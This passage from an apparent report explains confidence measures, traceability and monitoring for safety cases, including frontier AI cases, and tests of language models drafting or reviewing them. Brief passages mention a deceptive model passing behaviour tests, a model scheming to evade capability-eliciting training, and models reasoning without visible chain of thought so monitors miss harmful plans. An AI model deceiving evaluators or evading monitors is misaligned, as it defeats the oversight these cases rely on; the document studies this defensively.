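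The author also needs to know how much the evidence adds. The obvious measure is *P*(C|E), the probability that the claim C is true given the evidence E. But this can be high simply because people already believed the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend *confirmation measures*, which show how far the evidence supports the claim. One comes from the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It compares the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true with the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a version in 1952 that always falls between −1 and 1:

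(*P*(E|C) − *P*(E|not-C)) / (*P*(E|C) + *P*(E|not-C))

A result of zero means the evidence is irrelevant. Suppose a safe system passes each of two tests 95% of the time, but an unsafe system passes the strict test 30% of the time and the lenient one 90%. For the strict test, the measure is (0.95 − 0.30) / (0.95 + 0.30).

| | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a safe system passes | 95% | 95% |
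| Chance that an unsafe system passes | 30% | 90% |
| Confirmation measure for a pass | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Confidence after a pass, if it was 50% before | 76% | 51% |
| Confidence after a pass, if it was 90% before | 96.6% | 90.5% |

The pass rates assumed earlier for the Boeing 787 battery scan would give a measure of only 0.005. To use the measure, an engineer has to estimate how often an unsafe system would pass, which is often the hardest number to estimate. A test of good behaviour, however many questions it contained, would score zero if a deceptive AI model passed it as often as a trustworthy one.

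More of the same evidence also adds little. Bloomfield and Rushby use the rules of probability to show that a second piece of evidence helps most when it would be likely if the claim were true, but unlikely given only the first piece. After 400 quick closures in summer, we would expect another quick summer closure whether or not frost slows the barrier. A quick closure at −10°C would be much stronger evidence.

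They do not say how high a confirmation measure has to be. Barrett and colleagues suggest this is because the threshold depends on the system and the decision, so experts have to set it case by case.

### How far testing can go

Engineers who want to show by testing alone that a system rarely fails need a very large number of trials. Suppose they want to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. A system that fails exactly once in 10,000 uses, on average, has a 0.9999ⁿ chance of completing *n* trials without a failure. The engineers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

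*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

A single failure raises the number of trials required to about 47,000. The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use, or the result does not apply. In the target, "1 in 10,000" describes the system, while "95%" describes how well the evidence supports that description. Barrett and colleagues compare the second kind of figure to a weather forecaster's record. If a forecaster predicts sun, someone who knows that such forecasts are right 19 times out of 20 can be 95% confident in the prediction.

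Civil aviation's target for catastrophic failures is much stricter. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate it as about one per billion flying hours. Testing for a billion hours would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies of the system running at once.

Aircraft makers can justify their confidence because they have reasons, before testing begins, to expect few faults. If careful design and checking make them 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, then *n* hours without a failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more. Regulators can also start by seeking confidence in a few aircraft for a few months, rather than in a whole fleet for its lifetime, and add the experience from those flights. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that 10,000 hours of testing might then be adequate.

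Initial confidence can reduce the testing needed only if that confidence is justified. On this view, that takes "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, its hazards and how its makers have dealt with them. Nobody understands a large neural network this well, so AI developers cannot reduce testing in the same way.

### Combining ten claims

Suppose a safety argument depends on ten claims, and engineers are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If nobody knows how the claims are related, the probability is at least 50%, because the chance that any of them is false can't exceed the sum of the ten 5% doubts. It could be as high as 95% if the claims are either all true or all false.

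These are the "product" and "sum of doubts" methods, which Bloomfield and Rushby recommended in 2024. They also pointed out that an author who deletes one of the ten claims raises the calculated confidence from 60% to 63%, even though the argument has lost one of its supports. Their answer is that the author would have to repair the argument before calculating anything, because the remaining nine claims would no longer guarantee the conclusion. This protects against careless deletion only if someone notices that the claim was necessary.

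### A trial on a frontier AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the cyber inability template for frontier AI and worked through one branch, which covers new kinds of attack. Developers cannot test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so this branch relies on monitoring after release. Its claim is that the company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days.

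| Supporting claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Staff update the safety case within five days of detection | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The company takes the model offline within one day of the main claim becoming false | 80% | 70% | 56% |

A seventh figure, 80%, was for the side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay. Multiplying the seven figures gives 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. The other method, adding the doubts, gives zero confidence because they total 150%. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven figures would have to be about 99.3%, and a complete safety case would contain many more than seven.

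Barrett and colleagues made up the inputs to illustrate the method, so 17% isn't an estimate for any real company. It also wouldn't imply an 83% chance of disaster, since the company might miss its deadline when no serious attack was under way. The example shows how quickly moderate doubts build up and how the method can help set priorities. One defeater was that earlier attacks had gone undetected for many weeks, and another was that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. With the assumed values, refuting the first would raise the result to 25%, while refuting the second would raise it only to 20%.

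#### Where judgement came in

Some claims, such as those that only repeat a test score, need little judgement because the evidence settles them. But no data can show whether executives would really shut down a profitable model within a day, so someone has to forecast it.

Barrett and colleagues tried making such forecasts with the *Delphi method*, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They had no human experts available, so they instead used 50 copies of a small OpenAI language model, GPT-4o-mini, with roles such as economist or policy analyst. They first tested the panel on 100 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known. The panel was better calibrated on these questions than the forecasting site Metaculus, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened.

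The panel then rated eight defeaters from the cyber template. It gave a 67% probability that developers lack incentives to shut systems down and a 66% probability that evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks. Seven of the eight ratings fell between 62% and 73%. The other was 19%, for the possibility that a model schemes to evade the extra training used to bring out its abilities. Repeated runs varied by only a few percentage points, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage because outsiders could reproduce the figures. But 50 copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right.

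People also had to decide how much evidence was enough, how much overall confidence a release required and which residual doubts were acceptable. The last decision is especially difficult for new kinds of attack, because an assessor who doubts that monitoring would catch such an attack has to estimate the possible damage without knowing what the attack is.

This argument still had open defeaters, so under the rules of Assurance 2.0 it was too early to calculate a probability for it. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the fragment is incomplete and treat it as an exercise. They conclude, as Bloomfield and Rushby had advised, that the method is useful for comparing versions of an argument but not for establishing an absolute level of confidence.

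### Six answers from the same three numbers

In August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product and the sum of doubts for general use. In their December report they explain that both methods give very low confidence for large arguments and largely ignore how the argument works. Their new method depends on why the author split a claim into parts.

| How the claims relate | Calculation | Result |
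|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | Subtract the total doubt from 100% | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| All are needed, and each builds on those before it | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the later claims once the earlier ones hold | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk (50%, 30% and 20%) | Take the weighted average | 86.5% |
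| One removes all the doubts that the others remove | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the same conclusion in an independent way | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 100% | 99.7% |

The engineer therefore has to know how the claims are related before doing any arithmetic. The seven-day claim belongs in the third row, because nobody can respond to an attack before detecting it. Bloomfield and Rushby recalculated confidence in this claim as 21.8%, but they left out the 80% side-claim about delays. Including that side-claim brings the result back to 17%.

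The weighted average needs particular care. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with two hazards, where 60% of the risk comes from one, 30% from the other and 10% from all other cases. If confidence in how the system handles each is 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted average is 90.5%. That is a sensible figure for confidence that the system will cope with whatever happens next. Confidence that it copes with every hazard cannot be higher than 80%, because that claim is false if any part of it is false. A manager who saw only "90.5%" could not tell which claim the engineers had assessed.

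### Do the methods give believable results?

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods for quantifying confidence and published their findings in 2016 and 2017. They took examples from the methods' inventors, changed the inputs, and found that every method could give implausible results.

In one example, a system was considered safe if its engineers had dealt with every hazard on a list. Graydon and Holloway reduced the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, but the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Someone almost certain that the list was incomplete would still have calculated that the system was probably safe. In another example, two claims with confidences of 95% and 50% averaged 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten parts, each at 95%, raised the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

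They also found that the inventors usually illustrated their methods with examples rather than testing them in controlled experiments or against historical cases. According to Barrett and colleagues, they concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these failures occur when people use probability to decide whether an argument is sound. Under Assurance 2.0, assessors check the reasoning and resolve the defeaters before assigning probabilities, so they would reject an argument whose hazard list was almost certainly incomplete. Their formula also multiplies by the confidence in the side-claim. In the hazard example, overall confidence is 89.9% when confidence that the list is complete is 99.9%, and 0.009% when it is 0.01%. They call the splitting example contrived, because confidence in each small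 part should be lower than confidence in the whole.

The reply deals well with extreme cases, which an attentive assessor would catch anyway. It helps less when a claim is moderately doubtful, because assessors must then decide whether 80% confidence is enough to treat the claim as true. It also depends on a sound initial check. In a detached safety case, people have already accepted reasoning they do not understand, so a calculation that begins after that check is based on their mistake.

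One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples also gives an odd result. Engineers are 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from a separate analysis. If the two methods are independent, the combined doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. But the engineers are only 90% confident that the methods are independent, and multiplying by this figure gives 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Even if the methods overlap completely, the engineers still have the test results, so their overall confidence should be at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

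Bloomfield and Rushby do not answer the complaint about validation either, since they too support their method with worked examples. Nobody has yet shown that arguments with higher calculated confidence are true more often.

#### Separating doubt from ignorance

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single probability with three numbers that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The method is *compositional*, meaning that it uses fixed rules to calculate the confidence in a whole argument from the confidence in its parts and the connections between them. It works with Goal Structuring Notation and builds on a system called subjective logic.

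With *r* observations in favour of a claim and *s* against it, the usual formulas are:

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

A single probability would normally be 50% both for an engineer with no evidence and for one with 50 observations supporting a claim and 50 against it. Recording belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately shows the difference. The first engineer has an uncertainty of 1 and needs to start testing. The second has belief and disbelief of 0.49 each, with an uncertainty of 0.02, and needs to find out why the results conflict.

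For each connection, an assessor states how strongly to believe the conclusion if the supporting claim is true, and how strongly if it is false. This avoids the odd result in the software example, because the assessor can say that the test results still count even if the methods are not independent. Herd and colleagues also use different rules for combining independent and overlapping evidence, and they mark each assumption once they have used it to avoid counting it twice.

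The method still depends on judgement, and requires more of it, because an argument with 100 connections needs 200 of these conditional opinions. The formulas also count observations regardless of what they represent. The 400 summer closures at Mill Lane would give a belief of 0.995 and an uncertainty of 0.005. Those figures are reasonable for summer, but the engineer has to express any doubt about winter in the connection to the next claim, and one who had not thought of frost would not do so.

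Herd and colleagues illustrate the method with a simple example, so it is too early to say whether the method predicts which arguments are right. Bloomfield and Rushby had already argued that methods of this kind are better suited to weighing evidence than to assessing the reasoning built on it, because these methods are meant to assess soundness and strength at the same time.

### Does a number help the person who decides?

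Of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods for assessing confidence and only one had a positive view, according to Barrett and colleagues. Some doubted that varied evidence could be reduced to one number, or that the result would be trustworthy. The one supporter had used *Bayesian networks*, diagrams that show how the probability of one thing depends on others, and had found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

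Expressing confidence in words has problems too. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, and Bloomfield and Rushby report that this contributed to the failure. Had the officials used a number, they would have discovered the disagreement. But Bloomfield and Rushby also cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers relied on numerical risk estimates that did not properly account for what was unknown, while engineers had serious concerns about how rubber seals would behave in the cold.

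A calculation can help a manager to see why a small doubt matters. Bloomfield (2024) gives a formula for the expected probability of failure when engineers might be wrong about a system:

expected failure probability = confidence × target + (1 − confidence) × worst case

Suppose engineers are 95% confident that a protective device meets its target of failing no more than once in 10,000 demands, but it could fail once in 100 if they are wrong. The expected failure rate is then about 6 in 10,000, six times the target, and most of it comes from the 5% doubt. Raising confidence to 99% would reduce the rate to about 2 in 10,000. Limiting the worst case to 1 in 1,000, perhaps with an independent guard, would reduce it to about 1.5 in 10,000 with confidence still at 95%. The guard may therefore be worth more than further testing.

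Bloomfield and Rushby use a Bayesian network in the same way to study software tests. In their model, a correct program passes 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one passes 33.1% of the time, which gives a confirmation measure of 0.50. The main weakness is the *test oracle*, the reference that decides whether each output is right. If engineers first make sure the specification is easy to test, the oracle improves and an incorrect program passes only 13.3% of the time. The measure rises to 0.76, although confidence in a program that passes barely changes, from 99.5% to 99.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they invented the probabilities, and say that the relationships between them matter more.

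In these examples, people learn by choosing the inputs and changing them. A manager who sees only the final figure learns much less, and may argue about whether 94% is close enough to 95%. Bloomfield warns against this kind of bargaining and against reducing confidence to one dimension. A company target also gives engineers a reason to nudge uncertain inputs upwards until the result meets it. Small changes are enough, because in an argument with ten independent claims, raising confidence in each from 95% to 97% raises overall confidence from 60% to 74%.

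Barrett and colleagues propose showing executives the calculated confidence beside separate ratings of the evidence, the argument and the agreement among outside experts. This makes a weak argument harder to miss when the score is good, but the ratings are summaries too, and an executive could accept them without understanding them. Barrett and colleagues think the most realistic aim may be for developers and regulators to share a detailed understanding of the risks and of the work done to reduce them. For the seven-day claim, a regulator with that understanding would know that the low result comes mainly from doubts about detecting attacks and shutting down the model, and could ask the company what it planned to do about each.

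## Can tracing claims to evidence keep a safety case true to the system?

An assessor's confidence in a safety argument applies only to the system that the engineers tested. If the engineers later replace a part or the conditions of use change, the old evidence may no longer support the claims. *Traceability* means recording which evidence, assumptions and system version each claim depends on, so that engineers can work out which claims a change affects.

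### What to record

At Mill Lane, a useful record for the claim about closing time might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The barrier closes within 20 seconds |
| Evidence | Log of 400 timed closures |
| System version | Type 2 motor, control software 1.4, standard grease |
| Test conditions | June to August, 12°C to 31°C |
| Assumptions | Staff grease the bearings every year |
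| Owner | The crossing's maintenance engineer |
| Reopening events | A temperature below 12°C, a new motor, grease or software, or any closure longer than 18 seconds |

The original safety case contained only the claim and the evidence. The reopening events specify when the owner should reconsider the claim, and the 18-second limit gives a warning while the barrier still closes in time.

Under OpenAI's guidelines for training frontier models, the senior leader in charge of a training run is directly responsible for its safety case, and the company considers safety in performance reviews. If anyone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must reopen the case and start a plan to pause every affected run. Staff also keep tamper-proof records of what AI agents did during training, testing and internal use, so that investigators can check the original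 evidence.

New knowledge can reopen a claim even if the system stays the same. Habli and colleagues want engineers to be able to trace clinical risks to the way they train a model. In their sepsis example, the model might recommend an unnecessary vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure, so the developers penalise this during training. If doctors changed their view of which recommendations were risky, engineers could trace the medical claim to the penalty and see that they had to retrain the model.

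### A new camera

Suppose a manufacturer sells a car with an emergency-braking system like SMIRK. The system has a radar, a neural network that detects pedestrians, and a second network for the resemblance check. The manufacturer then fits a wider-angle camera to detect people sooner as they step off the kerb, and retrains the pedestrian detector on its images.

Both cameras take ten images per second, each 1,920 pixels wide, but the old one covers 60 degrees and the new one 90. A person 1.7 metres tall, standing 50 metres away, is about 57 pixels tall in the old images and 33 in the new ones. The old test results therefore cannot show whether the retrained detector will find distant pedestrians.

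| Claim | After the change | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes can stop the car from 70 km/h within 30 metres on a dry road | Survives | None, because the test involved only the brakes, the tyres and the car's weight |
| The radar tracks pedestrians up to 80 metres away | Survives | Confirm that nobody moved or reprogrammed the radar |
| Missing up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres is acceptable | Survives | Confirm that the car's speed and the image rate are the same |
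| The detector misses no more than 7% | Falls | Repeat the full test with images from the new camera |
| The resemblance check rejects very few real pedestrians | Falls | Retrain the second network and repeat its test |
| The system locates pedestrians to within 50 cm | Falls | Recalibrate for the new lens and measure again |
| The system processes ten images per second | Falls | Time the retrained detector |
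| The car brakes in time for pedestrians | Falls | Repeat the track tests once the other claims have passed |

A claim that loses its evidence may still be true, but the engineers have to repeat the tests to support it. They might save time by shrinking old images to imitate the new lens. That would be useful for early experiments, but to rely on the results they would have to show that the shrunken images are close enough to images taken with the new lens.

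The resemblance check is the easiest item to overlook because nobody changed it. Its network learned what pedestrians look like from the old camera's images, so it may reject real people who appear smaller in the new ones. A team that retested only the parts it had replaced would miss this problem. Catching it requires a record that the evidence for the check came from the old camera.

The record also has to be specific. If every entry lists only "car software, release 12", each new release reopens every claim, including the one about the brakes, and engineers will soon dismiss the warnings without reading them.

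### Automating the search

A large safety case has too many links to follow by hand. Engineers can instead connect the argument to a *design model*, a machine-readable description of the system's parts and how they interact. When someone replaces the camera, a program follows the connections from the camera to the two networks and then to the braking decision, marking every claim attached to a part along the way. This is called *change-impact analysis*.

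The program will usually mark more claims than it needs to. For example, it marks the claim about stopping distance because the brakes receive commands from software that depends on the camera. An engineer has to recognise that the distance depends on how hard the brakes grip, not on what triggered them, and record that reason when clearing the mark. The program will also miss affected claims if the design model omits a connection.

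Lee and colleagues propose three linked tools for AI systems. Developers would use a "builder" to import risk assessments and add results from tests and monitoring. The builder would update the safety case after each round of design or testing and keep the links between risks, controls and results. Regulators would use a "validator" to check that the evidence is authentic and the case is complete. A "registry" would store approved versions so that auditors could compare them.

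Lee and colleagues also apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. A case study of one system can show how a method works in practice, but researchers would have to run a comparison to find out whether the tools catch outdated claims that people would otherwise miss. They would give the same system change to teams with and without the tools, then compare what each team retested.

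Design models don't help when the change happens outside the company. Many AI products use a model that belongs to another company, which may update it without notice, as Lee and colleagues point out. If Fern, the pharmacy assistant, ran on such a model, its design model would look the same after the update. The pharmacy chain could repeat its 500 test questions every night and reopen the safety case if the answers changed, but it would miss any change those questions did not reveal.

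### Measuring whether claims hold in use

Engineers can also look for signs that a claim is false while the system is in use, as UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the standard lets whoever writes a safety case define "safe", but they must then argue that the vehicle meets that definition. A *safety performance indicator* (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold, attached to one claim in the safety case.

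Suppose the manufacturer claims that its system causes ghost braking no more than once per 100,000 km, and that a fleet of 1,000 cars drives 1.5 million km a month. The threshold is then 15 events a month. If the true average is 10, the count will exceed 15 by chance in about 5% of months. If the true average is 30, it will exceed 15 in almost every month.

The same indicator is much less useful for a fleet of 100 cars. The threshold drops to 1.5 events a month, so two events breach it. A fleet that averages one event a month meets the claim comfortably but will still breach the threshold in 26% of months. A fleet with twice the permitted rate will stay below the threshold in 20% of months.

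Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, say that a breach of an indicator's threshold shows that the claim is false. For a count of rare events, it is safer to treat a single breach as a reason to investigate. They also warn that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. For example, if all ten ghost-braking events in a month happened at one low bridge, the fleet would be well within the threshold but the bridge would be dangerous.

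#### Warning before an accident

A *lagging* indicator counts past harm or incidents, such as collisions. A *leading* indicator gives warning of harm to come, such as a rise in unexpected fail-safe activations. UL 4600 does not allow manufacturers to rely on lagging indicators alone. If the braking system caused one fatal collision per 100 million km, this fleet would average one about every five and a half years, and a count of fatal collisions would reveal the problem only after someone had died.

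A leading indicator for missed pedestrians might count how often a driver brakes hard for an object that the resemblance check has just rejected. Such a count might have revealed SMIRK's difficulty with construction workers if SMIRK had been in real cars, but it would include only the pedestrians that drivers noticed. The standard also strongly recommends comparing leading indicators' predictions with later incidents, because an indicator unrelated to incidents gives no useful warning.

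UL 4600 requires manufacturers to record which version of a part each measurement came from. Suppose 900 cars still have the old camera and 100 have the new one. In one month, the cars with the old camera have 9 ghost-braking events and those with the new camera have 6. The total of 15 is within the threshold, but the cars with the new camera brake for no reason four times per 100,000 km, four times the permitted rate. When planning a software update, the manufacturer must also consider whether the indicators need to change.

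#### Who monitors the indicators?

Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work for Volkswagen companies, set out the argument that a manufacturer implicitly makes when it uses indicators. The manufacturer has to choose the right indicators, collect and analyse breaches quickly, and respond before anyone gets hurt. It could respond by lowering the cars' speed, keeping them off certain roads, changing the software or training data, or taking the whole fleet out of service.

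Ratiu and colleagues then look for ways that argument could fail. A safety case may have too many claims for each to have an indicator, a leading indicator may not give enough warning, and engineers may not find the cause of a breach. They propose *meta-SPIs*, which measure whether the indicators are working. One detects an accident that no lower-level indicator predicted. Another detects a second breach of an indicator before engineers have finished analysing the first, a sign that the team can't keep up. A third detects further breaches after the manufacturer has deployed a fix.

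Meta-SPIs are useful because a company could otherwise collect breaches for years without learning from them. But the monitor for unpredicted accidents is a lagging indicator, so the company may not learn that its set of indicators was inadequate until an accident happens. Ratiu and colleagues call their proposal an initial step, leave validating the meta-SPIs to future work, and offer no results from a real fleet.

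### Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI

A *dynamic* safety case is one that engineers keep updating with evidence throughout the system's life. Ratiu and colleagues credit Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli with introducing the term in 2015. They add that the early research did not explain how to define monitors, connect a breach to a claim or respond to the breach. UL 4600's indicators partly address these omissions.

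In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* listed when and how to update a safety case after deployment as a question for further research. Lee and colleagues have since proposed linking safety claims to live measurements, building on earlier ideas for dynamic safety-case management systems. In the cyber inability argument, for example, the claim that a model cannot break into a practice network could depend on a test that reruns whenever the model gets a new tool. If the model broke in, the safety-case software would mark that claim, and every claim that relies on it, as unsupported.

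Regulation also makes some updates compulsory. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under European rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk. The requirement to respond to changes matters more than the six-month interval, because a model could gain a dangerous ability the day after a review.

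A reopening event is harder to choose for an assumption that weakens gradually. Developers often argue that they would catch a misbehaving model by reading the reasoning it writes out. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI call monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), but they expect more intelligent models to become harder to monitor in this way. They found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture make models better at reasoning without writing it down. A model that does this well could plan something harmful without writing anything that a monitor would notice. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

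Evidence that a monitor caught last year's model is weaker evidence about this year's, even though the engineers who wrote such a safety case may have made no mistake and every link from claim to evidence may still work. A developer could measure how many hard problems each new model solves without written reasoning, and decide in advance at what score it would reopen the claim. If the developer waited to choose that threshold until a model was ready for release, it would be tempted to set the threshold just above that model's score.

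### What links cannot show

A program can confirm that the Mill Lane log exists, that nobody has altered it and that it contains 400 entries. It cannot determine whether closures in summer support a claim about winter unless an engineer has specified that temperature matters. Similarly, every statement in the flight-crew training argument that Greenwell and colleagues criticised could have been linked to a genuine document, and the argument would have been no better.

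A safety case can also omit a hazard even when every claim is linked to evidence. Suppose the new camera sits higher on the windscreen, in a spot that the wipers don't reach. The old safety case didn't mention wipers, because they had always kept the glass in front of the camera clean and nobody thought of this as an assumption. The change-impact analysis therefore finds no link to wipers. The engineers repeat every test in the table with a clean windscreen, the system passes, and the program reports that evidence supports 100% of the claims, even though the camera won't be able to see once mud covers the glass.

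Someone who had driven the car in winter might have spotted the problem at once. Before running the program, a manufacturer could therefore ask mechanics and test drivers what else the change might affect. If they saw the program's list first, they might assume it was complete and look only at the claims on it.

Links also go out of date. If a safety case starts with 2,000 accurate links and loses 1% of the remaining accurate ones each month without repairs, about 430 will be wrong after two years. A reader can't tell which ones, so even the accurate links become less useful. Managers may prefer to spend time on new features rather than repairs, because an outdated link causes no visible trouble until someone relies on it. If the maintenance engineer at Mill Lane retires and nobody takes over as owner, the email triggered by the first night below 12°C will go unread.

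## What happens when AI writes or checks the safety case?

Writing and updating a safety case is slow, repetitive work, so companies have a reason to automate it. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges*. Researchers have tried using language models for four parts of this work, and a mistake has different consequences in each.

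| Use | Example at Mill Lane | If the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting arguments | Write the argument from the site drawing and the closure log | A false claim enters the safety case |
| Finding defeaters | List reasons why the barrier might close late | Engineers waste time on a pointless doubt, or overlook a real one |
| Translating claims into logic | Turn "the detectors register every train" into a formula | A program checks a different claim |
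| Judging finished cases | Advise the regulator on whether the argument is convincing | A faulty case passes, or a sound one is held up |

### Drafting arguments

Odu, Belle and Wang, in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, used LLMs to draft a safety case for Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's self-driving car platform. The Apollo safety case that *LLMs as Judges* adapted from their work covers the component that predicts how other road users will move. With 38 elements and 41 links between them, it is tiny compared with a 500-page document. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, report that when Odu's group compared generated safety cases with existing ones in 2025, the generated cases were "relatively good" but not good enough to certify a critical system without human intervention.

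A draft can resemble a good safety case and still be wrong about the system. A model given the Mill Lane log might well write that the 400 tests covered the conditions in service, because safety cases usually contain a sentence like that. An engineer writing the same sentence might remember that all the tests took place in summer.

Newer projects try to base the draft on real documents. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a program searches a company's files and gives the model relevant passages before it writes. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) applies this to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, and *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) proposes an evidence-based framework for medical devices. Retrieval makes a model less likely to cite a test that never happened, but it doesn't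 establish whether a real test supports the claim, a weakness it shares with traceability.

A regulator may not be able to tell which safety cases an AI model wrote. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) warns that this could be difficult, for example when the set of safety requirements is very large. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has asked operators since June 2026 to disclose their use of AI in safety cases, so it depends largely on their honesty.

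### Finding defeaters

CoDefeater, a method from 2024, uses a language model to look for defeaters, which are doubts about a safety argument. A test of this kind used 58 propositions from a safety argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Assessors compared the defeaters the model produced with those that people had already found, and rated each as a complete match, a partial match or no match. Graydon and Lehman (2025) report in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* that the model completely identified more than half of the known defeaters.

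This result is promising, but the comparison scores a model on how well it agrees with people. The most useful doubt would be one that nobody had thought of, but it would get no credit because it would match nothing on the list. Somebody would have to judge each new doubt on its merits, and experts do not judge these doubts consistently.

Rohlinger and colleagues examined 171 AI-generated defeaters from a 2024 study of two safety cases, one for the collider's protection system and one for a car's adaptive cruise control. Two safety experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. One defeater was that the collider's argument relied entirely on a single system to detect stray particles. It scored 2 for "what" and "where" but only 1 for "why", because it rested only on an assumption that the system might fail.

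The experts' agreement was weak. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two people on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two experts agreed on their ratings for 42 of the 75 reasons given in the cruise-control defeaters, or 56%. Chance would have produced about 57%, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was −0.02. The highest kappa for any part of either safety case was 0.44. Both experts gave top marks to most of the cruise-control reasons, one to 55 and the other to 50, but they disagreed about which ones were weak.

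Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to score defeaters, using the ones both experts had agreed on. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean it reproduced every label. The program is more consistent than two people, but it learned from their shared opinions, which could be wrong. A railway that used it to discard low-scoring defeaters might therefore discard the one about frost.

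Graydon and Lehman also point out that many published defeaters are just ways in which equipment can fail, such as a loss of power, which engineers should already have found in their hazard analysis. A model that mostly repeats that analysis adds little. If a company uses the model to replace the analysis, someone has to show that the model is at least as thorough.

### Translating claims into logic

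A computer can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but only if somebody first writes both as formulas. A language model can write the formulas quickly, and the program that checks them does not guess as a language model might. The risk is that the model mistranslates the premises or the conclusion.

Suppose a model has to translate "the detectors register every train". There are two easily confused formulas:

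train passes → detector signals

detector signals → train passes

The first formula is correct. The second means the detectors never give a false alarm, which could be true even if they missed half the trains. A program could build a valid proof on the second formula, and a manager who saw only the word "proved" would have no reason to check the translation.

Even a fairly low error rate would matter. Suppose a model changes the meaning of one claim in eight when it translates them into formulas. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten claims in an argument keep their meaning is 26%. Most of the formulas would be usable, but an engineer would still have to compare every one with its original sentence to find the wrong ones.

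### Judging finished cases

*LLMs as Judges*, published in November 2025 by researchers at York University in Toronto and the University of Ottawa, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers of three safety cases and a security case. The models carried out each of the four steps in Tim Kelly's review method separately. Each model repeated each step five times per case with each of three styles of instruction, which produced 960 reviews.

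One of the researchers rated every review after agreeing guidelines with a colleague. The table shows the average usefulness ratings, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), when the models had step-by-step instructions but no example.

| Step in the review | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the argument | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.15 | 3.7 |
| Check that it is well formed | 2.15 | 1.85 | 1.55 | 3.2 |
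| Check that it says enough to judge | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.15 | 3.95 |
| Try to defeat it | 3.45 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.55 |

All four models were most useful for checking form, which people need the least help with, and even there they were unreliable. One safety case, for a pump that delivers painkillers, used several labels twice. A few lines of ordinary code would find every duplicate. GPT-4.1 found them all in one review, but across the experiment the models reliably found only about half.

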